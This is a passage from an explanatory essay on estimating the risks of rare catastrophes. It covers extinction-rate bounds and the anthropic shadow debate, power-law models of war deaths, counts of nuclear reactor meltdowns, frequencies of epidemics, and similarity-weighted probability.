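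The risk presumably varied from one millennium to the next. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite fossil studies in which a constant risk fits well for many kinds of animal, and they show that if the risk varied, the same bound applies to its average. That average can be used as a forecast for next year only if the natural risk is no higher now than it was in the past. They set aside the possibility that technology, wider settlement and a larger population have reduced some natural risks, because a lower risk would still be below the upper bound.

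Other evidence is consistent with the bound. Fossil estimates of mammal extinction rates go up to 1.8 per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per species each year. The median species in the human family lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 years after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. One estimate is that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years, much more often than once every 87,000 years. But humanity survived the largest eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago, so these eruptions evidently don't always cause extinction.

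### Hazards that are new

For nearly all of those 200,000 years, the chance that a nuclear war would cause human extinction was zero because nobody had built a bomb, so our survival then is no evidence about the chance today. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their bound to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. *Extinction of the human species* makes the related point that science has created weapons in the past century, and ways of coordinating their use, that earlier people never faced.

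The nuclear record is 2,500 times shorter than the human one, so its bound is weaker by about the same factor. For a hazard that has existed for ten years, the rule's 5% bound is 26% a year, so the absence of an AI catastrophe so far excludes only very high rates.

Even within the 80 nuclear years, an average can hide large differences in risk from year to year. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If the chance was one in three that year and 0.5% in each of the others, the average was 0.9%, almost twice the chance in an ordinary year and far below the chance in 1962. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues combine Kennedy's odds with an assumption that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. On that assumption, the risk of extinction in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious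 bound for all natural causes. The natural record therefore does little to limit how large the new risk could be.

Some natural dangers have also changed. For example, a new disease that would once have killed one isolated group can now spread by plane. But an estimate of more than 1 in 1,000 a year for the extinction risk from natural disease implies that modern conditions have multiplied that risk by at least 14, using the most cautious bound, or at least 870, using the bound from the whole genus.

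### Records that only survivors can read

The record may be biased even for the old hazards. If an eruption had killed everyone 100,000 years ago, nobody would be here to count eruptions. Anyone who examines Earth's past will find only catastrophes that left survivors, however dangerous the planet is. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that risk estimates based on that past are therefore too low. The "anthropic shadow" is their name for the range of catastrophes too severe or too recent for us to have survived.

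Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe. It happens with probability $P$, and if it does, humanity survives with probability $Q$. Given that people are here now, Bayes's rule gives the probability that the catastrophe happened as

$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}.$$

If $P=0.5$ and $Q=0.1$, the eruption would strike 500 of 1,000 planets like Earth. People would survive on 50 of those and on all 500 planets without an eruption. Of these 550 planets, 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was one in two, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the estimate from history is too low by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as $Q$ falls towards zero, so they infer that the historical record should give us no confidence about events that nobody could survive.

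The correction would be tiny for nuclear war. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, $Q$ is 0.999 and the correction factor is about 1.001. The correction matters only for catastrophes that leave few survivors or none.

### Thomas's objection

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed even then. In his example, a man seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has died of a heart attack. He learns almost nothing about the diet, because he would have found ten such people even if it were unhealthy. If he had picked ten people at random in their youth and all of them had reached 100, he would have good evidence for the diet. Their reaching 100 is evidence only in the second case, and Thomas thinks humanity's survival is evidence in the same way.

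Suppose, for example, there are 100,000 calm planets, where the probability of an eruption in each million-year period is 1/11, and 100,000 dangerous ones, where it is 1/2. On both kinds, life survives an eruption one time in ten. We live on a planet where life has lasted eleven periods and there has been one eruption.

| | Calm planets | Dangerous planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 100,000 |
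| With life after eleven periods | about 39,100 | about 139 |
| With life and exactly one eruption | about 3,855 | about 54 |

Among planets that still have life, a single eruption is about four times as common on the dangerous ones (39%) as on the calm ones (10%). Ćirković and colleagues describe this effect. But among these planets, calm ones outnumber dangerous ones 281 to 1. A planet with our history is therefore about 72 times as likely to be calm as dangerous, and the observed frequency of one in eleven is a good guide. Thomas accuses his opponents of considering the two percentages but neglecting the 281-to-1 ratio.

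He treats events with no survivors in the same way. If a coin lands tails 1,000 times in a row, we should conclude that its chance of heads is close to zero. Similarly, a long history without an event that would have ended all life supports the conclusion that the chance of that event is close to zero.

One possible objection is that the coin-tosser would still have been there if the coin had landed heads. Thomas answers by imagining Jill, who lives on a Mars without volcanoes and studies Earth's history. Her existence doesn't depend on Earth's eruptions, so she can use Earth's survival as ordinary evidence. Jack, who lives on Earth, can know everything she knows about both planets. The only extra thing he knows is that he is Jack, and Thomas sees no reason why that should affect his view of volcanoes.

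The disputed step starts with a person who knows neither her name nor her planet, in a universe where all planets share one unknown eruption rate. If she matches her beliefs to the known chances at that stage, then learning which person she is will favour worlds with fewer people, because each person is a larger share of a small population. In the example, a universe of dangerous planets has 1/281 as many inhabited planets after eleven periods. If people exist only on those planets, and in equal numbers on each, this shift exactly cancels the evidence from survival. One eruption in eleven periods would then favour the dangerous rate by four to one.

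Thomas replies that people should match their beliefs to chances in ordinary situations, where they know who they are, and that everyday reasoning about coins should not depend on such a strange starting point. That seems reasonable, but it relies on a disputed view of how people should reason about their own place in the world, and he expects it to be controversial. He also notes that some philosophers would reject his requirement that Jack treat being Jack and being Jill as equally likely beforehand.

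The extinction bound depends less on the outcome. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether a selection effect could explain their result. They assumed that humans had to take some further step, such as developing language or science, before anyone could study the record. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the bound weakens only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, however slow the rate. On a planet with frequent extinctions, the few species that took the step would have done so early, so they would find a short history behind them. The bound fails only if the step takes a nearly fixed time close to 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, partly because people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

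Thomas thinks that even this adjustment is a mistake. We know that humanity has survived until now and that it has already taken the step. The probability of both facts together is

$$F_S(t)\,e^{-\mu t},$$

where $F_S(t)$ is the chance that surviving humans take the step within $t$ years. That factor doesn't depend on $\mu$, so it cancels when one compares different extinction rates, and the original bound stands.

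The disagreement continues, though critics of the anthropic shadow have gained support. The EA Forum, a discussion site, lists a 2022 post against the idea on its *anthropic shadow* page, two years before Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Eli Rose, who shared the paper there in September 2024, was more than 80% confident of eventually agreeing with all of it. That is one reader's first reaction, and it doesn't settle the question about people who don't know who they are.

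### When the argument itself may be wrong

For some catastrophes, experts calculate a tiny probability from theory instead of from a record. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Write $r$ for the reported probability, $f$ for the chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and $c$ for the chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall probability of catastrophe is then

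$$(1-f)\,r+f\,c.$$

Suppose that a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed, and if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed. Aven's slide about a doubtful assumption had the same structure. The correction hardly matters for large probabilities, where it might change 10% to 10.001%.

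One in a thousand is not a pessimistic figure for flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Physicists make serious mistakes too. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

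Ord and colleagues' main example is the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. An analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, put the risk from one such process below two in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps, and if each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere was 0.3%. Ord and colleagues add that Tegmark and Bostrom later found an actual flaw, which was that the analysis ignored the anthropic shadow. If Thomas is right, the analysis was sound on this point and the correction was mistaken, so experts made an error either way.

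According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. With the same two values of one in a thousand, the total is again one in a million. Once a calculated probability is far below the chance of a flaw, making it smaller barely changes the total.

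The method's weak point is $c$, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what value to give it. If $c$ were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the report's estimate of one in a billion would only double. The formula therefore shows that a reported probability may be far too low, but it doesn't provide a reliable replacement.

An independent argument for the same conclusion can reduce the doubt, because both would have to fail. The safety case for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider had three parts. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would decay at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed white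 dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Our existence doesn't depend on those distant stars, so their survival is evidence whichever side is right about the anthropic shadow.

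## How have these assumptions held up for wars, reactor accidents and epidemics?

Wars, reactor accidents and epidemics have long records that include catastrophes as well as quiet years. Historians have estimated battle deaths for wars fought since the 1820s, and usable figures on epidemics go back to about 1600. Nuclear plants have run for more than 14,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Statisticians in each field had to choose what counts as one case, then check whether the cases looked like draws from a single distribution.

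### Ninety-five wars

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist, claimed that the wars states fought between 1820 and 1945 began at a constant rate, so a long peace made a war the next year neither more nor less likely. He also claimed that the sizes of these wars followed the same distribution in every decade. If both claims are true, the sizes of the wars are exchangeable.

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested these claims on newer data. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), he used the Correlates of War dataset, which lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Each case is a war with at least 1,000 battle deaths, dated to the year it began. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), he reports that a new war began every 1.91 years on average, and that the largest, the Second World War, had 16,634,907 recorded battle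 deaths.

For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths, he fitted a *power law*. In that group, the chance that a war kills at least $x$ people is

$$\left(\frac{x}{7061}\right)^{-0.53}.$$

To check the fit, he generated artificial datasets of wars from the fitted power law. About 78% of them matched the power law less well than the real wars did, so the power law is plausible. The same check on the gaps between wars gave 13%, which is also too high to reject a constant rate by the usual 5% standard.

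### What a heavy tail does to a forecast

A distribution has a *heavy tail* when very large values are much more common than under a bell curve. Clauset imagines that the heights of Americans followed a power law with today's average of 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking down a line of these people would pass long runs of tiny ones and might conclude that Americans were shrinking, until one giant greatly raised the average.

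With an exponent of 0.53, a war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare. The fitted distribution has no finite average, so the average size of observed wars never converges, however long the record. A few quiet decades would therefore often occur even if nothing had changed.

The exponent also has a standard error of 0.07, which affects estimates for the largest wars most. The formula above predicts a war as deadly as the Second World War about once every 220 years. Raising the exponent by one standard error changes this to 375 years, and lowering it by the same amount changes it to 125. Clauset averaged over many fits and estimated one such war every 161 years, with a 43% chance of at least one in a century.

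Extending the curve further leads to the absurd conclusion that a war with eight billion battle deaths, about the world's entire population, would happen roughly every 6,000 years. The true distribution must fall below the curve at some point, but no recorded war is large enough to show where.

### Sixty years of peace as a run of luck

Clauset called a war large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the deadliest quarter of wars. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. Many people call the second period the *long peace*, and in a 2011 book the psychologist Steven Pinker presented it as part of a general decline in violence.

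To see whether chance could explain the long peace, Clauset ran many simulations that kept the starting years of the 95 wars and drew a new size for each at random from the list of actual sizes. In the simulated histories, 62% had a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars, and 11% had a period as violent as 1914 to 1939. He then extended the simulations into the future. If large wars keep starting every 12.8 years, the long peace will have to last about another 100 years before it can be distinguished from chance at the 5% level. The 2018 paper gives 100 to 140 years. Even with no large war anywhere after 2003, the long peace would reach that level only a few decades sooner.

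The 62% is the chance of a quiet stretch *somewhere* in the 181 years. If large wars arrive at a constant rate, the chance that five or fewer of the 24 fall in the last 64 years is about 10%. The fairer figure depends on why we look at those years. People began to speak of a long peace because they had noticed how few large wars there had been, which favours the 62%. But the atomic bomb and the United Nations both date from 1945, so there was also a reason to expect a change around then.

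Neither figure is low enough to reject a constant rate, but the test could easily have missed a real change. By the usual standard, only four or fewer large wars since 1940 would have counted as evidence of a decline. Even if the true rate had halved after 1939, the chance of a count that low, called the test's *power*, would have been only about 39%. The analysis makes a dramatic change unlikely, but Clauset says it can't exclude a modest one.

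He left out civil wars because they have different causes and fewer of them are very large. Including them would have given him about four times as many cases and a more powerful test, but it would have mixed unlike things. He also didn't divide deaths by world population. Population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always makes violence appear to fall, and he sees little evidence that wars grow in proportion to the number of people alive. Pinker prefers the per-person figure because it approximates the risk to an average person.

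A constant worldwide rate could also hide regional changes that cancel out. Clauset suggests that Europe became more peaceful after 1945 while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. If so, wars would be at most partially exchangeable, and the overall rate would be a poor forecast for any one region.

### Looking for the year in which war changed

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) analysed the same 95 wars in *Statistical sightings of better angels* and reached a different conclusion. They found evidence that the sizes of wars had changed, most likely in 1950. For each possible year, their *change-point* method fits one distribution to the earlier wars and another to the later ones. The best estimate is the year for which the two distributions together make the record most probable. Simulations then show which other years would fit nearly as well.

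An earlier analysis by the group had pointed to 1965 as the break, and PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* reports Céline Cunen's caution that this date was not "bomb-proof". The group later settled on the Korean War, but Nils Lid Hjort told the University of Oslo magazine Apollon that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. He was more confident that there was a difference than about its date. Håvard Mokleiv Nygård told Science Norway that wars after the Korean War killed a quarter as many people as those before it.

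Cunen (2018) criticizes the method in her own doctoral thesis, *Wars and Whales*. The method assumes one abrupt change and estimates its date, so it will produce a year even if nothing changed. It also can't represent gradual change or cycles. She partly answers the criticism by estimating how big the change was. Some of those estimates were large and statistically significant, notably for the size that three quarters of wars fall below. She thinks the group should perhaps also have run a general test for any change, which is closer to what Clauset did.

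The two results conflict less than they seem to. Clauset counted only large wars, while Nygård and colleagues modelled the whole range of sizes, which gave them more information and a better chance of detecting a shift. But much of that information comes from medium-sized wars. A fall in the typical size of a war is good news, but it is weak evidence about the chance of another world war unless one assumes that the whole distribution shifts together.

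Other researchers have found more than one change. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) first tested the standard methods on 1,000 simulated power-law datasets, each with 600 values and a single change in the middle. Most methods failed to detect exactly one change. Using the method they judged most suitable, they found changes in the real data around 1910 and 1950, and also around the 1830s and 1994.

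They included civil and colonial wars as well as wars between states, and their account of the data shows how much the number of wars depends on what counts as one war. The Second World War could be one case or several, since Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931, and one could even merge both world wars into a single conflict. Death tolls are no more certain. The usual estimate for the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China is 20 million dead, but Correlates of War lists about 111,000 battle deaths for its second phase and gives no figure for its first, because the number is unknown.

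Newer work has added assumptions to compensate for the small number of wars. Fagan and colleagues did not favour any date in advance, but *Pi-Change* (2026) enters the two world wars as likely change-points and looks for others. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) combines battle deaths with counts of how often certain words appeared in print, an idea that came from Pinker. The word counts help only if the language and the wars changed at the same time, which the paper calls a strong assumption.

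The dispute remains open. Fagan and colleagues mention a study by Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb that found no change in data going back to the year 60, and another by Michael Spagat and Stijn van Weezel that found one for some definitions of a large war. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller also thought that the apparent decline was a statistical anomaly, according to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*

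### Eleven melted cores, or two accidents

Engineers also use *probabilistic safety assessment* to estimate how often a nuclear reactor's core will melt. They list the sequences of failures that could cause a melt, give each step a probability, and combine the probabilities. *General Conclusions*, a book chapter on nuclear accidents, puts the usual results between one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years and one in 100,000. It also counts 11 actual melts in 14,400 reactor-years, or about one in 1,300.

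The number of reactor accidents depends on how an accident is defined. In *How Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque include core melts that released no radioactive material, such as the little-known ones at Chapelcross in Scotland and Saint-Laurent in France, which had two. A stricter definition would cover only accidents at level 7, the top of the international scale for nuclear events. The table applies four definitions to the same 14,400 reactor-years.

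| What counts as one case | Cases | Reactor-years per case | Average wait with 400 reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reactor whose core melted | 11 | 1,300 | 3.3 years |
| Each core melt, with Fukushima's three reactors as one case | 9 | 1,600 | 4 years |
| Each reactor in a level 7 accident | 4 | 3,600 | 9 years |
| Each level 7 accident (Chernobyl and Fukushima) | 2 | 7,200 | 18 years |

People on different sides can count different accidents. The anti-nuclear group WISE counts four level 7 meltdowns, three of them at Fukushima. But one tsunami disabled all three of those reactors, so their meltdowns were hardly independent. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, a count that leaves out most of the lesser-known core melts.

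Every row in the table implies more frequent accidents than the engineers' figures do for the same type of accident. The engineers' range for core melts implies one every 25 to 250 years among 400 reactors, compared with one every 3.3 or 4 years in the table. For major accidents, *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) contrasts one every 25 years, based on past events, with one every 2,500 years, based on safety assessments.

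### Which reactors belong together

The 14,400 reactor-years come from very different machines. Chapelcross and Saint-Laurent had gas-cooled reactors with graphite cores, Chernobyl was a Soviet design, and Fukushima had boiling-water reactors. An accident rate estimated from all of them may not apply to pressurised-water reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque list two core melts in reactors of that type, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989.

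If such reactors supplied half of the total, or 7,200 reactor-years, their two melts give a rate of one per 3,600 reactor-years. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 1,000 to one in 30,000, which overlaps the engineers' range. The interval for all eleven melts runs from one in 730 to one in 2,600 and falls outside that range. The evidence against the safety assessments is therefore statistically strong only when one pools designs that an engineer would want to keep separate.

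New reactor designs have almost no operating record of their own. WISE's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* cites the manufacturer Areva's estimate that its EPR reactor would have one core-damage accident in 1.6 million years. By the rule of three, supporting that figure from experience alone would take 4.8 million reactor-years without an accident, or 12,000 years with 400 such reactors. Until then, the estimate rests on the engineers' model, and past meltdowns in other designs mainly show how accurate such models tend to be.

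### Letting the accident rate change

Using a single rate for the whole nuclear age also assumes that nobody learned from earlier accidents. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014), in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, asked how much the 2011 disaster should change the expected frequency of accidents. In an earlier working paper, they rejected the standard methods because these treat accidents as independent. They used a moving average that gives recent years more weight, and found that Fukushima raised the estimated risk of a core melt somewhere in the world in the following year by a factor of ten.

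A simplified version shows where such a jump comes from. Suppose each year counts 10% less than the one after it and the number of reactors stays the same. By the end of 2010, the eight melts from 1959 to 1989 count as only 0.3 of a melt in total. A year later, Fukushima's three melts have raised the total to 3.3, about eleven times as much. If Fukushima counts as one case, the total rises about fourfold. A plain count would have risen from 8 to 11, or by 38%.

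The tenfold jump in the estimate reflects what the analysts had learned from Fukushima, or thought they had, since reactors in France or Canada did not become ten times as dangerous in March 2011. If the true rate was constant, the analysts overreacted to one accident after 21 years without a core melt. If the rate had been falling, the plain count overestimated the risk before Fukushima because it gave full weight to melts in the 1960s. Eleven melts in half a century are too few to show which is right.

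### Accidents that outgrow their own curve

The cost of nuclear accidents has an even heavier tail than the size of wars. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) puts the expected cost of Fukushima at $170 billion and derives a tail exponent of 0.4. With that exponent, an accident ten times as costly is only 2.5 times as rare, and the largest accident typically accounts for about 60% of the total cost.

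One way to get more data on the tail is to include smaller events. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis* uses energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool's list of 99 events that killed someone or did more than $50,000 of damage. Compared with that list, the safety assessments understated the frequency of events costing over a billion dollars by a factor of about 100. Spencer Wheatley, Sovacool and Didier Sornette later studied the risk in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015, final version 2017). According to WISE, they said that statistical studies had "almost universally" found that the engineers' method dramatically understated the risk.

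Sornette calls an event a *dragon king* if it is too large to belong to the distribution that fits the others. *Multiple Outlier Detection* concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings in both damage and radiation released, though its tests lose power when they use only the top 20 accidents. If this is right, small accidents and disasters are not exchangeable even within one design, because the worst cases involve an additional process, such as a failure that spreads from one reactor to the next. Extending the curve from small accidents would then give too low an estimate.

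### Four centuries of epidemics

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) allowed one part of the process to change and kept another fixed. They collected 476 epidemics since 1600, merging outbreaks of the same disease that overlapped in time into one case, wherever in the world they occurred. They left out epidemics that were still going on, such as HIV and COVID-19, and those that vaccines or effective treatments had ended. They therefore excluded everything after 1945 from the main analysis, which left 395 cases, 182 of them with a known number of deaths.

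They measured an epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by world population. The influenza of 1918 to 1920 killed about 32 million people by the estimate they used, which gives 5.7 deaths per 1,000 people per year. They then fitted one distribution to all the diseases and centuries together. It puts the chance that an epidemic reaches an intensity of $i$ deaths per 1,000 per year at

$$0.38\left(1+\frac{1.40\,(i-0.001)}{0.0113}\right)^{-0.71}.$$

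For $i=5.7$ this is about 0.35%. The fit was good across nearly four orders of magnitude of intensity, and it remained good when they randomly changed each historical figure by up to 50%. They took this as support for assuming that the distribution of intensity is the same in every period.

The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold, with long rises and falls, so Marani and colleagues estimated it separately for each 20-year period. Because so few epidemics are as intense as the one in 1918, the yearly chance of another is roughly the number of epidemics per year times 0.35%. They put that chance at 1.1% around 1918, which corresponds to about three epidemics a year. At the rate recorded from 2000 to 2019, the chance was 0.25%, or one such epidemic every 400 years, with a 95% interval of 332 to 489 years. A conventional analysis with a constant rate gave 235 years for all periods.

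That narrow interval covers errors in the historical figures but not uncertainty about the assumptions. Marani and colleagues acknowledge that some of the variation in the number of epidemics comes from changes in how well people recorded them, though they think this mostly affects the early centuries. The estimate for today also combines recent outbreaks with a distribution of intensity from before 1945, so it assumes that new diseases appear as they do now but spread as they did before antibiotics and most vaccines. If environmental damage makes new diseases appear three times as often, which Marani and colleagues consider consistent with recent trends, the 400-year estimate falls to 127 years.

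COVID-19 shows how much an epidemic's estimated rarity depends on conditions such as the government response. At 2.5 million deaths a year, its intensity was 0.33 per 1,000, which their model would expect about every 59 years. But lockdowns and contact tracing had reduced the number of deaths. One estimate was that some countries would otherwise have had eight times as many. Using that figure, they got an intensity of 2.63 per 1,000 and an interval of 209 years.

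The definition of a case matters here too. *Global, regional, and national impact of epidemic disasters on health workforce equality* counts epidemics by country and finds 1,185 from 1990 to 2019, about 40 a year. Marani and colleagues count only 81 since 1945. Both counts can be correct, but the chance that a case becomes a catastrophe applies only to cases defined the same way as those used to estimate it. Ignoring this and multiplying 40 epidemics a year by 0.35% would predict a pandemic like that of 1918 every seven years.

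In an earlier conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extrapolated the curve much further. Assuming that a vaccine takes a year to arrive, they estimated that a pandemic killing most of the world's population would now occur at least once every 12,000 years on average. That is more than thirty times the length of their record, which contains no epidemic near that size. Like the estimate for a war with eight billion deaths, theirs depends on the curve keeping its shape far beyond the largest events, in this case the 1918 pandemic.

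### Many cases, few catastrophes

All three records are large because they include many events that were not catastrophes. The Second World War was one of 95 wars, two accidents reached level 7 in 14,400 reactor-years, and none of the 395 epidemics was more intense than the influenza of 1918. Analysts can use the smaller cases to estimate how often wars, core melts and outbreaks begin, and sometimes to see that the rate has changed, as it clearly did for epidemics. To estimate the rate of catastrophes from these cases, they have to assume that large events come from the same process as small ones and that this process will stay the same. Only the few largest events can test that assumption, so the tests have the least power for the catastrophes being forecast.

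Narrowing the reference class makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer of them, as happened with pressurised-water reactors. Widening it, by adding civil wars or obsolete reactors, gives tighter intervals, but the estimated rate may not describe any particular kind of war or reactor. The moving average for reactor accidents was a compromise that kept the old cases but gave them less weight. But it discounted them only for their age, and a 1979 core melt in a reactor like one's own may be more informative than a 2011 melt in a different kind of reactor.

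## How are past cases weighted by their similarity to the case at hand?

The moving average for reactor accidents discounted past cases only for their age. A forecaster can also discount them for other differences from the case she is forecasting. She gives each past case a *similarity weight*, which determines how much it counts towards the estimate. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, propose defining an event's probability this way.

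In one example, Mary has to decide whether to have a risky operation. Her doctor has records of earlier patients, but they differed from her in age, weight and blood pressure, and had different surgeons. Counting them all equally would ignore these differences, but counting only patients exactly like Mary might leave him with none.

### The formula and its two extremes

Write $y_i=1$ if past patient $i$ had a complication and $y_i=0$ if not, and let $s_i$ be that patient's similarity weight. The *similarity-weighted frequency* is

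$$\frac{\sum_i s_i\,y_i}{\sum_i s_i},$$

which is the share of the total weight that belongs to patients who had a complication. Suppose that five past patients have weights of 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and that the second and fifth had complications. The estimate for Mary is then

$$\frac{0.8+0.1}{1+0.8+0.5+0.2+0.1}=\frac{0.9}{2.6}\approx 0.35.$$

If the doctor weights all five patients equally, the formula gives the plain frequency, 2/5 or 0.4. He could instead give a weight of 1 to patients who match Mary in every recorded respect and 0 to everyone else. The formula then gives the frequency among the matching patients. If only the first patient matches her, that frequency is 0/1, or zero.

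The estimate can depend heavily on a single weight. If the doctor decides that the second patient was less like Mary than he had thought and lowers that patient's weight from 0.8 to 0.3, the estimate falls to 0.4/2.1, or 0.19. Similarity weights therefore don't remove the reference class problem, because the doctor now has to decide how much each case counts instead of which cases to count. Gilboa and colleagues still regard this as progress, because they think the weights can come from the data.

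The same formula gives a middle option for the redesigned rocket. If each launch before the redesign counts half as much as a later one, the estimate is 1.5/150, or 1.0%.

Unlike Laplace's rule, the formula adds no imaginary cases. An event that has never happened therefore gets a probability of zero, whatever the weights, and a record with only one case gives either 0% or 100%. Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, admit that the single-case result is extreme and say the formula is meant for large databases, where they think it may be acceptable to give zero probability to something nobody has observed. That is hard to accept for nuclear war, which would get a probability of zero after 80 years without one.

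### The axioms behind the formula

Statisticians already used similar formulas, in kernel estimation, to predict one quantity from others. Billot and colleagues wanted to know what someone must believe about learning from cases to end up with a weighted average. They began with two axioms. The first, *invariance*, requires that the order of the cases in a database make no difference. The doctor can still give recent patients more weight by recording the date of each operation as one of the patient's characteristics.

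The second is the *combination axiom*, which they also call concatenation. Suppose that one database, $D$, leads to the probability $p(D)$, and another, $E$, leads to $p(E)$. The axiom requires that the two together lead to

$$\lambda\,p(D)+(1-\lambda)\,p(E)$$

for some $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1. If one hospital's records put Mary's risk at 20% and another's put it at 30%, the combined records must put it somewhere in between. In the weighted formula, $\lambda$ is the share of the total similarity weight that belongs to the first hospital's patients.

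Gilboa and colleagues defend the axiom by imagining that Mary gets a second opinion. The two doctors reason the same way but have seen different patients, and both tell her that the operation is more likely to succeed than fail. Most people would find this reassuring and wouldn't ask the doctors to pool their records in case the combined data supported the opposite conclusion.

The theorem concerns rules that turn any database of cases into probabilities for at least three outcomes, such as cured, unchanged and dead. It excludes rules whose probabilities all lie on a single line. Any other rule satisfies both axioms if and only if it gives each case a positive weight and its own set of probabilities, then takes the weighted average of those probabilities. The rule fixes the weights, except that they can all be multiplied by the same positive number.

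Two further assumptions lead to the formula used for Mary. An outcome that doesn't appear in the database must get a probability of zero, and exchanging the names of two outcomes throughout the database must exchange their probabilities. None of these assumptions determines which weights the doctor should use. Billot and colleagues compare their result to the axioms for Bayesian reasoning, which require a person to have a prior but don't specify it.

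Most forecasts of catastrophes have only two outcomes, since the event either happens or doesn't, and for two outcomes the axioms are too weak to guarantee that the estimate is a weighted average. For example, a forecaster who always squares the plain frequency would estimate 16% from 2 complications among 5 patients. The frequency in two combined databases lies between their separate frequencies, so its square lies between their squares. Her rule therefore satisfies both axioms, even though it isn't a weighted average. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler fill this gap in *Empirical Similarity* with axioms about how a person ranks the possible estimates by plausibility.

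The proof for three or more outcomes also had a gap. To compare the weights of two cases, Billot and colleagues add a third case, chosen so that the probabilities suggested by the three cases do not lie on one line. They state that such a third case always exists, but none does when the first two cases suggest the same probabilities, because two identical points lie on one line with any third. This is common, because in the formula for Mary all patients with the same outcome suggest the same probabilities. For example, any two patients who died both suggest a 100% probability of death. Wang (2019), in a comment also titled *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, supplied the missing arguments and extended the theorem to cover this situation.

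The combination axiom is less convincing for long records without an event. Under Laplace's rule, the estimate for nuclear war falls from 2.4% after 40 years without one to 1.2% after 80. The axiom rules this out, because if two 40-year records each give 2.4%, the combined record must too. Laplace's rule breaks the axiom because its imaginary cases matter less as real ones accumulate. That seems a better way to learn about rare catastrophes, since another 40 years without one should make a forecaster less worried.

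### Getting the weights from the record

Two doctors who choose the weights by judgement can look at the same five patients and get estimates of 0.35 and 0.19. Gilboa and colleagues therefore estimate the weights from past cases, choosing those that would have best predicted the known outcomes. They call the result *empirical similarity*.

They first choose a formula for similarity. If patients $a$ and $b$ have recorded characteristics $x_a^1,\dots,x_a^m$ and $x_b^1,\dots,x_b^m$, their similarity is

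$$s_w(a,b)=\exp\left(-\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m}w_j\,(x_a^j-x_b^j)^2}\right).$$

Each $w_j$ determines how much characteristic $j$ matters. If the $w_j$ for blood pressure is zero, differences in blood pressure have no effect, and if it is very large, patients whose blood pressure differs from the current patient's get almost no weight.

The statistician next tries out a set of values for the $w_j$. She removes one patient from the database, predicts that patient's outcome from all the others with those values, and squares the error. She does this for every patient and adds up the squared errors. She then searches for the values that minimize the total and uses them in the formula for Mary.

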